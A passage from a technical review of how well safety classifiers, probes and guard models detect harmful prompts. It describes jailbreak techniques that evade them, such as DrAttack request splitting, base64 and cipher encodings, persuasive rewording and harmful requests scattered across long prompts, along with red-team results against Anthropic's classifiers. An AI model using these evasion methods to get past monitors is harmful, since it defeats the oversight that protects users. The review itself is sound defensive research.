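The AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.477, which is below chance. If the features had lost all the safety information, the AUROC would be close to 0.5, and sampling error might explain the difference. But a total loss is hard to believe, since another team built a good detector of personal data on autoencoder features from the same model family. Some mismatch is more likely. Features that indicated harm in the training data may have indicated the opposite in the test data, or the autoencoder may have received activations unlike those it learned to encode. The gap of 0.39 is therefore a poor estimate of how much information the autoencoder discards.

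Rahman attributes this to the training objective, which favours the directions in which activations vary most, as principal component analysis did in the earlier two-feature example. It can therefore ignore a direction that varies little but separates safe from unsafe prompts. In Rahman's analysis of safety-relevant directions, one component accounted for 13% of the variance in the reconstruction and 58% of the variance in the part the reconstruction left out.

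Features may still be useful for explaining verdicts. Rahman proposes a filter called InterpGuard, which detects jailbreaks with a probe on raw activations (AUROC 0.957 on held-out datasets) and computes features only for the prompts the probe flags. For 98% of harmful prompts, the ten most active features included one for a safety concept. Such features can still be poor detectors, because a feature for weapons can also be active on a harmless question about a museum.

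### Where autoencoder features did better

Other teams have found an advantage for features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used synthetic prompts to train detectors for prompts about biological weapons, working with activations from a small 18-layer model and from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On the smaller model, features gave an AUROC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90 when the test prompts were translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Raw activations did slightly better on the human-written dataset.

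Features cannot hold more safety information than the activations, so their advantage must come from helping a classifier learn more easily and generalize better to new data. Turgeman and Tirer's projections had a similar advantage when labelled examples were scarce.

Three choices made a large difference in Anthropic's experiments. The team used the same chat formatting to train the language model, the autoencoder and the classifier. They added more biology text to the autoencoder's training data. They also took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt instead of its value at the last token, and features outperformed raw activations on the synthetic data only with this last change.

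Kantamneni and colleagues argue that taking the highest value of each raw activation over a prompt made the comparison unfair. A feature's highest value is informative because the feature has a meaning, but a single raw activation usually has none, so the same method works poorly. They instead used a raw probe that learns which tokens to weight most. On 60 of their tasks, autoencoder probes with pooled features beat raw probes on the last token 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when the engineer could choose the better of the two raw probes.

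*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, reports that features outperformed raw activations on safety-related tasks, with F1 scores above 0.8. The same objection applies here because, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out, the features came from many tokens and the raw activations from only one. *NExT-Guard* (2026) monitors autoencoder features without any training on safety labels and outperformed supervised safeguards, but those safeguards did not use the same activations, so the result does not measure what the autoencoder loses.

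Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the remainder left after subtracting the reconstruction from the true activations. Giving its output to the main classifier along with the features closed the gap wherever features had done worse than raw activations, which supports the idea that the autoencoder had discarded part of the signal. But a classifier on the remainder alone did about as well as one on features or raw activations. The team suspects that the sparsity penalty shrinks feature values, which leaves a trace of every feature in the remainder. If so, a good score on the remainder does not show that the features lack the signal.

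The most practical evidence for features comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire built a detector of personal data for the Japanese technology company Rakuten, which has since put it into service. The detector marks individual tokens in English and Japanese user messages that belong to names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages, then tested it on real ones.

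Probes on features found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations, including raw-activation probes that learned which tokens to weight. The feature probes also did better when Goodfire corrupted some of the training labels, but they had no advantage on English text alone. A small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task matched the feature probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half of the tokens was enough. Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability methods, but it reported these unfavorable results.

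The studies differ in many conditions at once:

| Study | What the classifier detects | What changes between training and test | Text used to train the autoencoder | Better input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent in a prompt | New sources and jailbreaks | General text, then chat | Raw activations |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 yes/no properties | Translation, altered names, harder examples (eight tasks) | General text | Raw activations, on most tasks |
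| Bricken and colleagues | Prompts about biological weapons | Translation and encoding | General text with extra biology | Features |
| Bricken and colleagues | Prompts about biological weapons | Human-written prompts | General text with extra biology | Raw activations, slightly |
| Goodfire | Personal data, token by token | Real messages instead of synthetic ones | English and Japanese web text | Features |

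Goodfire suggests that its shift from synthetic to real data was larger than the shifts in earlier studies. It also used a smaller autoencoder, with eight features per activation where most others had 32, and its data included a lot of Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The choice of classifier may matter too. Goodfire's best probes used decision trees, which split the data on one value at a time. This probably suits features better than raw activations because a single feature often has a meaning. Bricken and colleagues also found that trees worked better on features than on raw activations, although logistic regression beat both.

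Results with translated text were opposite in two of the studies. Features helped Anthropic's detector with other languages, but the "living room" feature failed in French. The result probably depends on whether the autoencoder has learned a feature for the concept or only for its English name. This is a reason to test a safety filter on each harm category in each language instead of relying on a general conclusion about autoencoders.

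### Information bottlenecks in reward models

Autoencoders compress activations without regard to the task. An information bottleneck compresses a representation while training it for one. It minimises

prediction error + β · I(X;Z),

where I(X;Z) is the information that the representation keeps about the input and β is the price of each bit. A high β forces the network to discard whatever helps its predictions little.

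Researchers have used this method on reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers train language models to earn high scores, so if the reward model favours an irrelevant cue, such as length, the language model learns to optimise for it. *InfoRM* (2024) uses a bottleneck to filter out such cues.

*Compression at a Cost*, a 2026 workshop paper by Liu and Shukla, examines what else the bottleneck removes. Liu and Shukla trained reward models on safety preferences with different values of β, then trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck to track which features survived. The spurious features vanished, but the safety features also became weaker. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, ordinary models scored higher on average than the best bottleneck model. Liu and Shukla conclude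 that the bottleneck produces models that specialise in safety and judge other qualities less well.

The formula gives one reason why useful features can disappear. Suppose a detail appears in a share p of all pairs of answers, people always reject the answer that contains it, and nothing else predicts their choice. Recording whether the detail is in the left answer, the right answer or neither yields p bits about the preference and adds h(p) + p bits to I(X;Z), where h is the entropy function from the earlier sections. With prediction error in bits, the network does best to drop the detail once β exceeds p / (h(p) + p). This threshold is 0.33 for a detail in half of all pairs and 0.11 for a detail in one pair out of a hundred. With β at 0.2, the network would keep the common detail and drop the rare one, even though each determines the choice whenever it appears. In this way, a reward model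 trained on safety preferences could lose rarer considerations of helpfulness, and one trained on general preferences could lose rare kinds of harm.

As described above, an autoencoder can miss information in the activations. A feature that disappears after the bottleneck in Liu and Shukla's experiment may therefore have survived in a form that the second autoencoder did not learn. The lower score on RewardBench does not depend on autoencoders, so it is stronger evidence that the bottleneck hurts performance.

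Stricter constraints can also be harmful. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) warns that methods that force preferred and rejected answers to have similar distributions can give the same scores to groups of answers that serve different functions. The paper proposes removing specific biases instead.

Scores can also bunch together as a side effect of ordinary training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned reward models on narrow datasets, including harmful ones and a harmless control about politeness in medical answers. The spread of scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark shrank by a factor of three to six in every case, including the control. Accuracy fell by less than 5.5 points, because it depends only on which answer scores highest.

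Shrinking every score by the same factor is reversible, so it loses no information, but it leaves smaller margins between good and bad answers. On the safety questions, scores shrank 1.36 and 1.51 times as much after harmful training as after the control. Only the models with harmful training later preferred harmful answers, and their scores had bunched together before they did. A team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the early change.

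### The connector in image models

The two image connectors described earlier belong to Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues also tested a third model, LLaVA, and used a second measure of information loss.

The first measure, neighbour overlap, is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that stay the same after its representation passes through the connector. Li and colleagues also used the representations to search a collection of bird photographs for other pictures of the same species.

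A second network predicts the original vector of each patch from the connector's output. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the original and predicted vectors. Li and colleagues gave this network more parameters than the connector so that its size would not limit the reconstruction.

| Model | Vectors per image, before → after | Neighbour overlap on the bird photographs | Right species in top five, before → after | Reconstruction error on everyday photographs |
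|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 → 576 | 0.40 | 21.8% → 17.2% | 0.087 |
| Idefics2 | 576 → 64 | 0.39 | 30.8% → 25.3% | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 → 144 | 0.08 | 11.7% → 26.4% | 1.069 |

Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-VL's search results improve because its developers kept training the image encoder along with the rest of the model. Both measures are also affected by the loss of details irrelevant to the task, so they are closer to the total information I(X;Z) than to information about any particular label.

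The reconstruction error also depends on the network that rebuilds the representation. For LLaVA's connector, a simple network with 27 million parameters had an error of 0.050 on one set of photographs, and a transformer with 40 million parameters had an error of 0.237. Because the connector was the same, the difference reflects only how well each network learned. Li and colleagues used a simple network for LLaVA and transformers for the other two models, which may account for part of the gap between LLaVA and the others. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether an error comes from the connector or the rebuilding network.

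Comparisons within one model avoid this problem. The team sorted images by reconstruction error and used a standard measure to score how well each model's captions agreed with human captions. On everyday photographs, Idefics2 scored 41 for the quarter with the highest error and 66 for the quarter with the lowest. LLaVA scored 74 and 87, while Qwen2.5-VL showed little difference.

The location of the error matters too. One dataset consists of photographs taken by blind people, with questions about them and a mask marking the part of each picture that holds the answer. LLaVA's answers were less accurate when its connector lost more detail inside the masked area, but losses elsewhere did not hurt accuracy. When asked for the fifth number in one picture, LLaVA answered "18" instead of "8". The patches showing the correct number were among the ten with the highest error.

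Li and colleagues tested question answering, captions and bird search, but no harmful images, so their figures do not show how much a connector would reduce the accuracy of an image safety filter. An equivalent experiment for safety would train one detector of harmful images on the patch vectors before the connector and another on those after it. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which probes could still classify images from the internal layers of vision-language models, so a filter for broad categories such as nudity may lose little accuracy. The connector is more likely to lose small details, such as a few words on a sign that turn an ordinary photograph into a threat.

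### Classifiers on general-purpose text embeddings

An embedding model compresses a prompt much more than most of these steps do. The filter that Ahmed and colleagues built turns every prompt into 384 numbers. They trained seven kinds of classifier on the same embeddings, with AUROCs from 0.969 to 0.990. Logistic regression reached 0.984, so most of the usable signal was available to a linear classifier. At the default threshold, the best classifier caught 95.9% of harmful prompts.

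These scores do not isolate the loss in detection caused by the embedding. The paper reports that Llama Guard 2, which receives the full prompt, caught 95.2%, but it was trained on different data. The datasets may also have made the task easier. All the harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, and all the harmful training prompts came from a collection of attempts to provoke Anthropic's chatbot. A classifier could learn to recognise the style of each source, much as a probe could have used question marks in Smith and colleagues' early data, and would then score well even if the embedding preserved style but not intent.

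In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared how well embedding models and language models rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, to decide which pages were fit for training a new model. They fine-tuned the embedding models on the safety ratings, which allowed the encoders to retain more of the information needed to predict the ratings. The strongest filter used the higher of two scores, one from an embedding model and the other from the language model Qwen 2.5 7B, but it flagged more harmless pages than the embedding models did alone.

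A model could misjudge an article even with access to the full text. Llama 3.1 8B gave a danger score of 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses that opened with a joke about the end of the world. The model cited self-harm and radiation as its reasons.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested the classifier on attacks that were not in its training data. It caught all 60 prompts that ended in strings of nonsense characters, giving them an average harm score of 0.79, compared with 0.002 for harmless prompts. At its threshold of 0.25, it missed all 60 prompts built with DrAttack, a method that splits a harmful request and hides the pieces in a harmless-looking template. Those prompts scored 0.05 on average. Phrases that present the request as research or education shift the embedding towards harmless text.

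Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 DrAttack prompts. Ahmed and colleagues state that this caused no false positives, because no harmless prompt scored above 0.027. That conflicts with their other results, in which the classifiers wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless prompts even at 0.25, so the false positive rate at 0.03 is unknown. If the DrAttack prompts do score consistently higher than harmless ones, the embedding has kept some information about the harm, and the filter missed these prompts because its fixed threshold was too high.

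The filter caught all 100 encoded prompts when it decoded the base64 text before computing the embedding, as it normally does, but only 7 without the decoding step. The embedding model may have discarded the meaning of the encoded text, or it may have kept traces that a classifier trained on plain text could not use. A new classifier trained on embeddings of encoded prompts could show that the information is there by succeeding on fresh examples, but if it failed, both explanations would remain possible.

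## Experiments that separate lost information from misread information

Ahmed and colleagues could not tell whether their embedding model had lost the meaning of the encoded prompts or their classifier had failed to use it. Researchers can separate the two by training a probe on the same representation and comparing its outputs with the classifier's. If the probe detects harm in prompts that the classifier passes, the information was present and the classifier misread it. It is hard to make sure that the probe detects harm itself and not something that accompanies harm in the test data.

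### Comparing a guard's activations with its verdicts

Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so that a probe could not separate the two sets by subject. Each guard received every request in plain text and in 19 altered forms. Most of these were ciphers or codes, and others changed the characters' appearance or the order of the text. All were exactly reversible, so an altered request carried the same safety information as the plain one.

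The team trained a linear probe on a guard's activations for the plain requests, then used it on the altered requests without retraining. A probe trained on altered requests could have succeeded by picking up any difference between the two sets, even if the guard could not read the text. In the same pass through the network, the team compared the guard's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where it gives its verdict. For each harmful request there are four possible outcomes:

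| | Guard blocks the request | Guard passes the request |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harm | The guard works as intended | The guard represented the harm but did not act on it |
| Probe detects no harm | The guard may be reacting to the unusual format | The guard never represented the harm |

The two failures in the right-hand column need different remedies. More training on verdicts can help a guard that represented the harm, but a guard that never did first needs the text in a readable form, for example by decoding it.

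Neither failure is information loss in the strict sense. The alterations are reversible, and the injectivity theorem suggests that two different requests almost never produce the same state. A guard that "never represented" the harm has failed to turn the text into a form a linear probe can use, much like a reader of the encrypted text in Xu and colleagues' example.

### What each control removed

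To decide whether the probe detected anything in a given alteration, the team started with a standard significance test. They shuffled the harmful and harmless labels 200 times and checked whether the probe's real AUROC was higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. By this test, the probe worked on 17 of the 19 alterations for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. A report that stopped here would have concluded that both guards understood most of the ciphers and let the harmful requests through anyway. Three further controls removed most of these results:

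| Control, each added to the ones above | Alterations left, Llama Guard 3 | Alterations left, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Matching for length | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with unreadable alterations | 4 | 4 |
| Testing on requests the probe had not seen | 3 | 4 |

The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Ranking requests by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.65, and the alterations largely preserve the difference in length. The team therefore shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, so that a probe that detected only length would no longer pass the test.

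For the next control, the team asked the two guards' base language models to restore the plain text. Llama Guard's base model restored nothing in 12 of the 19 alterations, and WildGuard's restored nothing in 14. If the guards inherited these limits, at most 7 of the original results for Llama Guard and 5 for WildGuard could be genuine. The team measured the probe's AUROC on the unreadable alterations and required its AUROC on every other alteration to exceed the average on the unreadable ones by two standard deviations.

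This removed the most striking result of the first analysis. Llama Guard had blocked none of the 100 requests written in one cipher, while the probe indicated that it represented the harm in 77 of them. But the underlying model could not decode that cipher at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high apparent detection rate with a block rate of exactly zero is typical of a false result, and also looks like the finding most worth publishing.

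The last control in the table checks for memorisation. Each altered request also appeared in plain text in the probe's training set, so the probe could score it by recognising the request instead of detecting harm. The team retrained the probe on half of the requests and tested it on altered versions of the other half, over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The unreadable alterations could not have exposed this problem, because a probe can recognise a request only if the guard has partly read it.

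Other experiments show how easily a probe can mislead. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 48 prompts with about 4,000 activations each. On the training prompts, the probes perfectly separated politically sensitive prompts from others, but they also perfectly separated food from technology and fit randomly shuffled labels. On prompts left out of training, shuffled labels gave chance accuracy, while the true labels gave between 73% and 100%. Maruyama and Pace, in an exploratory blog post about Olmo 3 7B, report that a harmfulness probe reached an AUROC of about 0.9 near the start of the model's training, before the model had learned much. When they reworded the test prompts, early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the probe had relied largely on particular words.

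The guards' verdicts also needed a control, because every altered request came with a sentence announcing the encoding, and a guard might block anything with that sentence. On one alteration, WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests, but it blocked 44 of 100 harmless, unaltered requests with the same announcement. The team excluded this result, which left three alterations for each guard.

### How much misread harm was left

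Of the three remaining alterations, only a change to the surface of the text gave a clear result for both guards. Llama Guard represented the harm but passed the request in 8 of 100 cases, and WildGuard did so in 7. Without the control for memory, these figures would have been 17 and 23. Another alteration left the words intact and served only as a comparison. On the third, the number of requests that a guard represented as harmful but passed was too small to distinguish from zero.

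Zhang and colleagues treat the 8 detections for Llama Guard and the 7 for WildGuard as lower bounds, because a probe that has not seen the requests detects fewer of them. But their counting method can also inflate these numbers. It counts a harmful request as represented if the probe scores it higher than 75% of the harmless requests with the same alteration, so it also flags about a quarter of the harmless ones. A probe that could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones would still flag about 7 of the 29 harmful requests that WildGuard passed, the same number the team found. It would flag about 4 of the 17 that Llama Guard passed, compared with the 8 found. The evidence that the classifiers misread harm they had represented is therefore modest for Llama Guard and weak for WildGuard.

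The team found little sign that the guards blocked requests only because of their format. On the three remaining alterations, this happened in at most 1 of 100 cases per guard, but that count came from a probe that had seen the requests and used a very lenient threshold. With the usual threshold and unseen requests, the count rose to between 7 and 26, so the test is inconclusive.

Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful requests in any cipher. The team reports these cases as unmeasured rather than concluding that the guards could not read them, because a failed probe shows only that this type of classifier found no reliable signal at the layers and positions tried. Under one surface alteration, for example, the probe did not pass the controls for either guard, yet Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests and only 53 of 100 harmless ones. Its activations must have contained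 something that told many of them apart.

A probe can succeed even if the guard's verdict doesn't depend on what the probe found. To test whether it does, researchers would have to remove the probe's direction from the activations and check whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues propose this as the next experiment.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of this type on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that the chat format adds. At each position, they averaged the activations separately for harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless requests that it had answered.

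When the model wrongly answered harmful requests, its activations at the end of the request were mostly closer to the average for harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, a few tokens later, they were closer to the average for harmless requests. The model had represented the harm, but its later activations reflected the decision to answer.

The difference between the two averages gives a direction for harmfulness at the first place and a direction for refusal at the second. Adding either direction to a model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show whether the two directions represented different things. The team therefore followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No"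 to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The model's judgement of harm therefore depends on the harmfulness direction, and a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful.

Several types of jailbreak weakened the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal strong. Persuasive rewording sometimes weakened the harmfulness signal too, so that the model represented a harmful request as harmless. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and compared it with Llama Guard 3 on requests that the chat model had handled wrongly:

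| Chat model | Guard | Persuasive rewording caught | Jailbreak templates caught | Wrongly refused harmless requests recognised as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 76% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 65% | 100% | 79% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 18% | 91% | 50% |
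| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 75% | 54% | 92% |

Latent Guard did better in most cases, so the chat models' activations often contained usable evidence of harm that neither the models' replies nor the separate guard's output reflected. Persuasive rewording was still the hardest attack for Latent Guard on two of the three models, which fits the finding that this attack can change the harmfulness signal itself.

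In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues trained a small network on the final-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B. On unseen prompts from the same collection as its training data, the network separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the prompts were direct or disguised. It stopped many harmful prompts that the model and Llama Guard 3 had let through, but it also blocked more harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The network received the activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. Both findings can be true because a trained network can use information that has little effect on which average an activation is closest to.

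Frank found a similar division in political censorship. Removing the direction for politically sensitive topics from four models stopped the censorship, and three of the models then answered accurately. The fourth often substituted the wrong historical events, apparently because its factual knowledge and its censorship shared a direction.

### A guard whose classes merged

In these studies the signal was present, but the model failed to act on it. Further training can also damage the signal itself. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset to simulate a company adapting a guard to its own field. They measured how well the last layer separated harmful from harmless prompts by dividing the distance between the two class averages by the sum of the spreads around them.

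| Guard | Separation before | Separation after | Distance between averages before | Distance between averages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.68 | 0.00 | 12.19 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.47 | 12.34 | 9.97 |
| WildGuard | 0.97 | 1.01 | 11.03 | 7.94 |

By the measure of separation, the two classes merged completely in Granite Guardian, partly in Llama Guard, and not at all in WildGuard. The team also measured each guard's refusal rate on harmful prompts, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. They conclude that the training disrupted WildGuard's decision step and left its representation largely intact, which would make the drop in refusals a case of misread information.

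The refusal counts are weak evidence. The team looked for refusal phrases in the outputs from 20 prompts, but guards normally return a label such as "unsafe". Even before the extra training, Llama Guard produced a refusal phrase for only one of the 20 prompts. The extra training also used Alpaca, which contains general instructions and answers, while a company adapting a guard would probably use labelled moderation examples.

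Hossain and colleagues did not train a new classifier on the damaged representations, so their experiment does not show whether the safety information was lost. The separation score cannot settle this, because it adds up the spread over all dimensions, while a classifier needs only one direction that separates the classes. If two classes differed by 3 standard deviations in one of 4,096 dimensions and not at all in the others, their separation score would be about 0.02, yet a linear classifier could be right 93% of the time.

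A new linear classifier would therefore probably work for WildGuard and perhaps for Llama Guard. Granite Guardian is harder to judge. If the two averages coincide, logistic regression gains nothing, as after concept erasure, but a nonlinear classifier might still succeed. The similarity between Granite Guardian's new and old activations fell to 0.00, which would be consistent with a last layer that returns the same numbers for every prompt. No classifier could recover anything from such a layer. An earlier layer might still be usable, since the activations changed most in the deepest layers.

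The team prevented the collapse by adding a penalty for moving the activations along safety-relevant directions, and Granite Guardian's separation after training was then 0.55. Zhao and colleagues trained a chat model on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The model began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the request barely changed.

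### The claim that one degree of drift breaks a classifier

A classifier can also fail when the model that supplies its input changes, as when a company updates its language model but keeps a probe fitted to the old one. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that this failure can be abrupt. They trained a logistic regression classifier to detect toxic comments from unit-length embeddings, then perturbed the embeddings without retraining the classifier. Its AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50 after a perturbation they describe as roughly 1° of rotation.

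The disturbance was far larger than 1°. It added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise had a typical length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. The embedding has a length of 1 and the noise is almost perpendicular to it, so the noise turns the embedding by about 31°. A turn of 1° would require a standard deviation of only about 0.0006 per coordinate.

Sahoo and colleagues attribute the collapse to a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, and state that classifiers fall to chance below about 3. Their formula divides the square of a typical score by the variance that the noise adds to it. At 2.79, the typical score lies √2.79 ≈ 1.67 standard deviations of noise from the decision threshold, and the noise has about a 5% chance of pushing it to the wrong side. At a ratio of 3, the chance would be about 4%. The formula therefore does not predict a collapse, although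 a classifier with larger weights than it assumes would be more affected by the noise.

The team also tried two other disturbances. One added the same small vector to every embedding, which at a size of 0.02 does correspond to about 1°. This shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, apart from a small effect of rescaling the embeddings to length 1, so the ranking and the AUROC should hardly change. Yet the team reports AUROCs of roughly 0.46 to 0.52 for all three disturbances at their largest size. This is hard to explain and may point to an error in the evaluation.

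The remaining disturbance mixed each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself. At the sizes used, this mixing is reversible, so it loses no safety information, and a classifier retrained on the disturbed embeddings should recover nearly all of its performance. Retraining could not undo the random noise, but a real update is more like a reversible change than like noise, because the new model also computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure. The team did not retrain the classifier in these experiments, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

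Their claim that instruction tuning makes toxic content harder to detect is also uncertain. They compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the result may come from size or other differences between the models.

At the point of collapse, the classifier's average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Noise can push scores across the threshold without leaving them close to it, so an operator who monitors confidence may not notice the collapse.

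### What real updates do to old classifiers

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested frozen probes on real modifications of two language models, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. The probes detected harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests that only sound unsafe. After quantization, AUROC fell by 0.05 or more for only 1.9% of probes. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about 14% it dropped below 0.70.

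The drop in performance depended on what the probe detected. Performance fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal data, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for requests that only sound unsafe. Duan then trained new probes on the updated models' activations, and these recovered most of the lost performance. The signal had mostly moved to a different direction in the activations, which the old probe did not read.

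An old probe can also work again without new labels. The operator records the old and new models' activations on the same unlabelled texts, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies it before the old probe. This repaired all 111 damaged cases that Duan examined, but by a lenient standard, which counted a repair as successful if it regained half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

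*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) after the model was fine-tuned on refusals. Probes that used each activation's similarity to a fixed set of reference examples lost fewer than 5 points on average. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes trained on four base models still worked on their chat and distilled successors without retraining, so an old probe can still work after the representation rotates.

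Retraining a probe does not always restore its original score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used probes to track a property unrelated to safety as a model went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe retrained at each stage fell to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss may mean that some information was lost, or that it became harder for a linear probe to use.

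Probe results also depend on which token is probed. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes transferred well between base models and their post-trained versions at the tokens of the text, but only partly at the final token, where the answer forms and where many safety probes are applied. In four of six model families, even probes trained and tested on the post-trained model could extract less at the final token than probes trained and tested on the base model, on at least one collection of texts.

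A model update can break a filter even if the old probe still ranks prompts almost perfectly. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. In the main comparisons, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would cause this increase without changing the AUROC.

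In this case, the threshold may be the only thing out of date, with no safety information missing and the probe's direction still right. Mapping new activations to old ones did not reliably fix the problem. With one type of map, the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Choosing a new threshold from stored harmless prompts required no new labels and brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the first group of updates. But this repair depends on the stored prompts being harmless. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the new threshold was so high that the filter flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

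## Evidence from classifiers in deployed language models

Companies that run large chatbots can test their filters on real traffic and against paid attackers, which few of the researchers above could do. The filters these companies describe differ in what information the classifier uses. A classifier may receive the answer with or without the question, use one layer of activations or all of them, and average over the tokens or score each one separately.

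### The answer with or without the question

Anthropic's first filters of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers, used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking parts of a long prompt, in addition to the disguised answers mentioned in the first section.

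If P is the prompt and A the answer, the chain rule gives

I(Y;P,A) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;P|A).

A classifier that reads only the answer loses the information in the last term. Adding a second classifier that reads only the prompt may not recover it, because harm can depend on the combination of the two. In the earlier example of two yes/no features, an item was harmful if exactly one feature was present. If the prompt shows whether one feature is present and the answer shows whether the other is, each text alone carries zero bits of safety information, but together they carry one bit.

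The exchange classifier that replaced this pair first classifies the prompt, then classifies the prompt and answer together after each new batch of tokens. The team reused the existing prompt classifier for this without special training.

Outside testers, offered rewards of up to $35,000, then looked for a single method to make the protected model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted it as a serious failure if one method got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

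| System | Protected model | Red-team queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

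The failure rate halved when one classifier read the whole exchange, but the counts are small. If the first two systems had the same true failure rate, a difference this large in favour of the exchange classifier would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The three systems that read whole exchanges together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large from the first system would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. However, the two later systems also used newer classifiers, and their testers had higher rewards and some different questions.

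The protected models also differed, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier work at Anthropic found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Classifier size is a more serious problem for the comparison. The old answer classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so part of the gain may come from using a more capable model rather than from adding the question to its input.

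The number of queries also depends on the classifier. To exclude people who used the free access for other purposes, the team counted queries only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier puts more testers above that threshold, which adds queries to the total and lowers the failure rate.

### One layer or all of them

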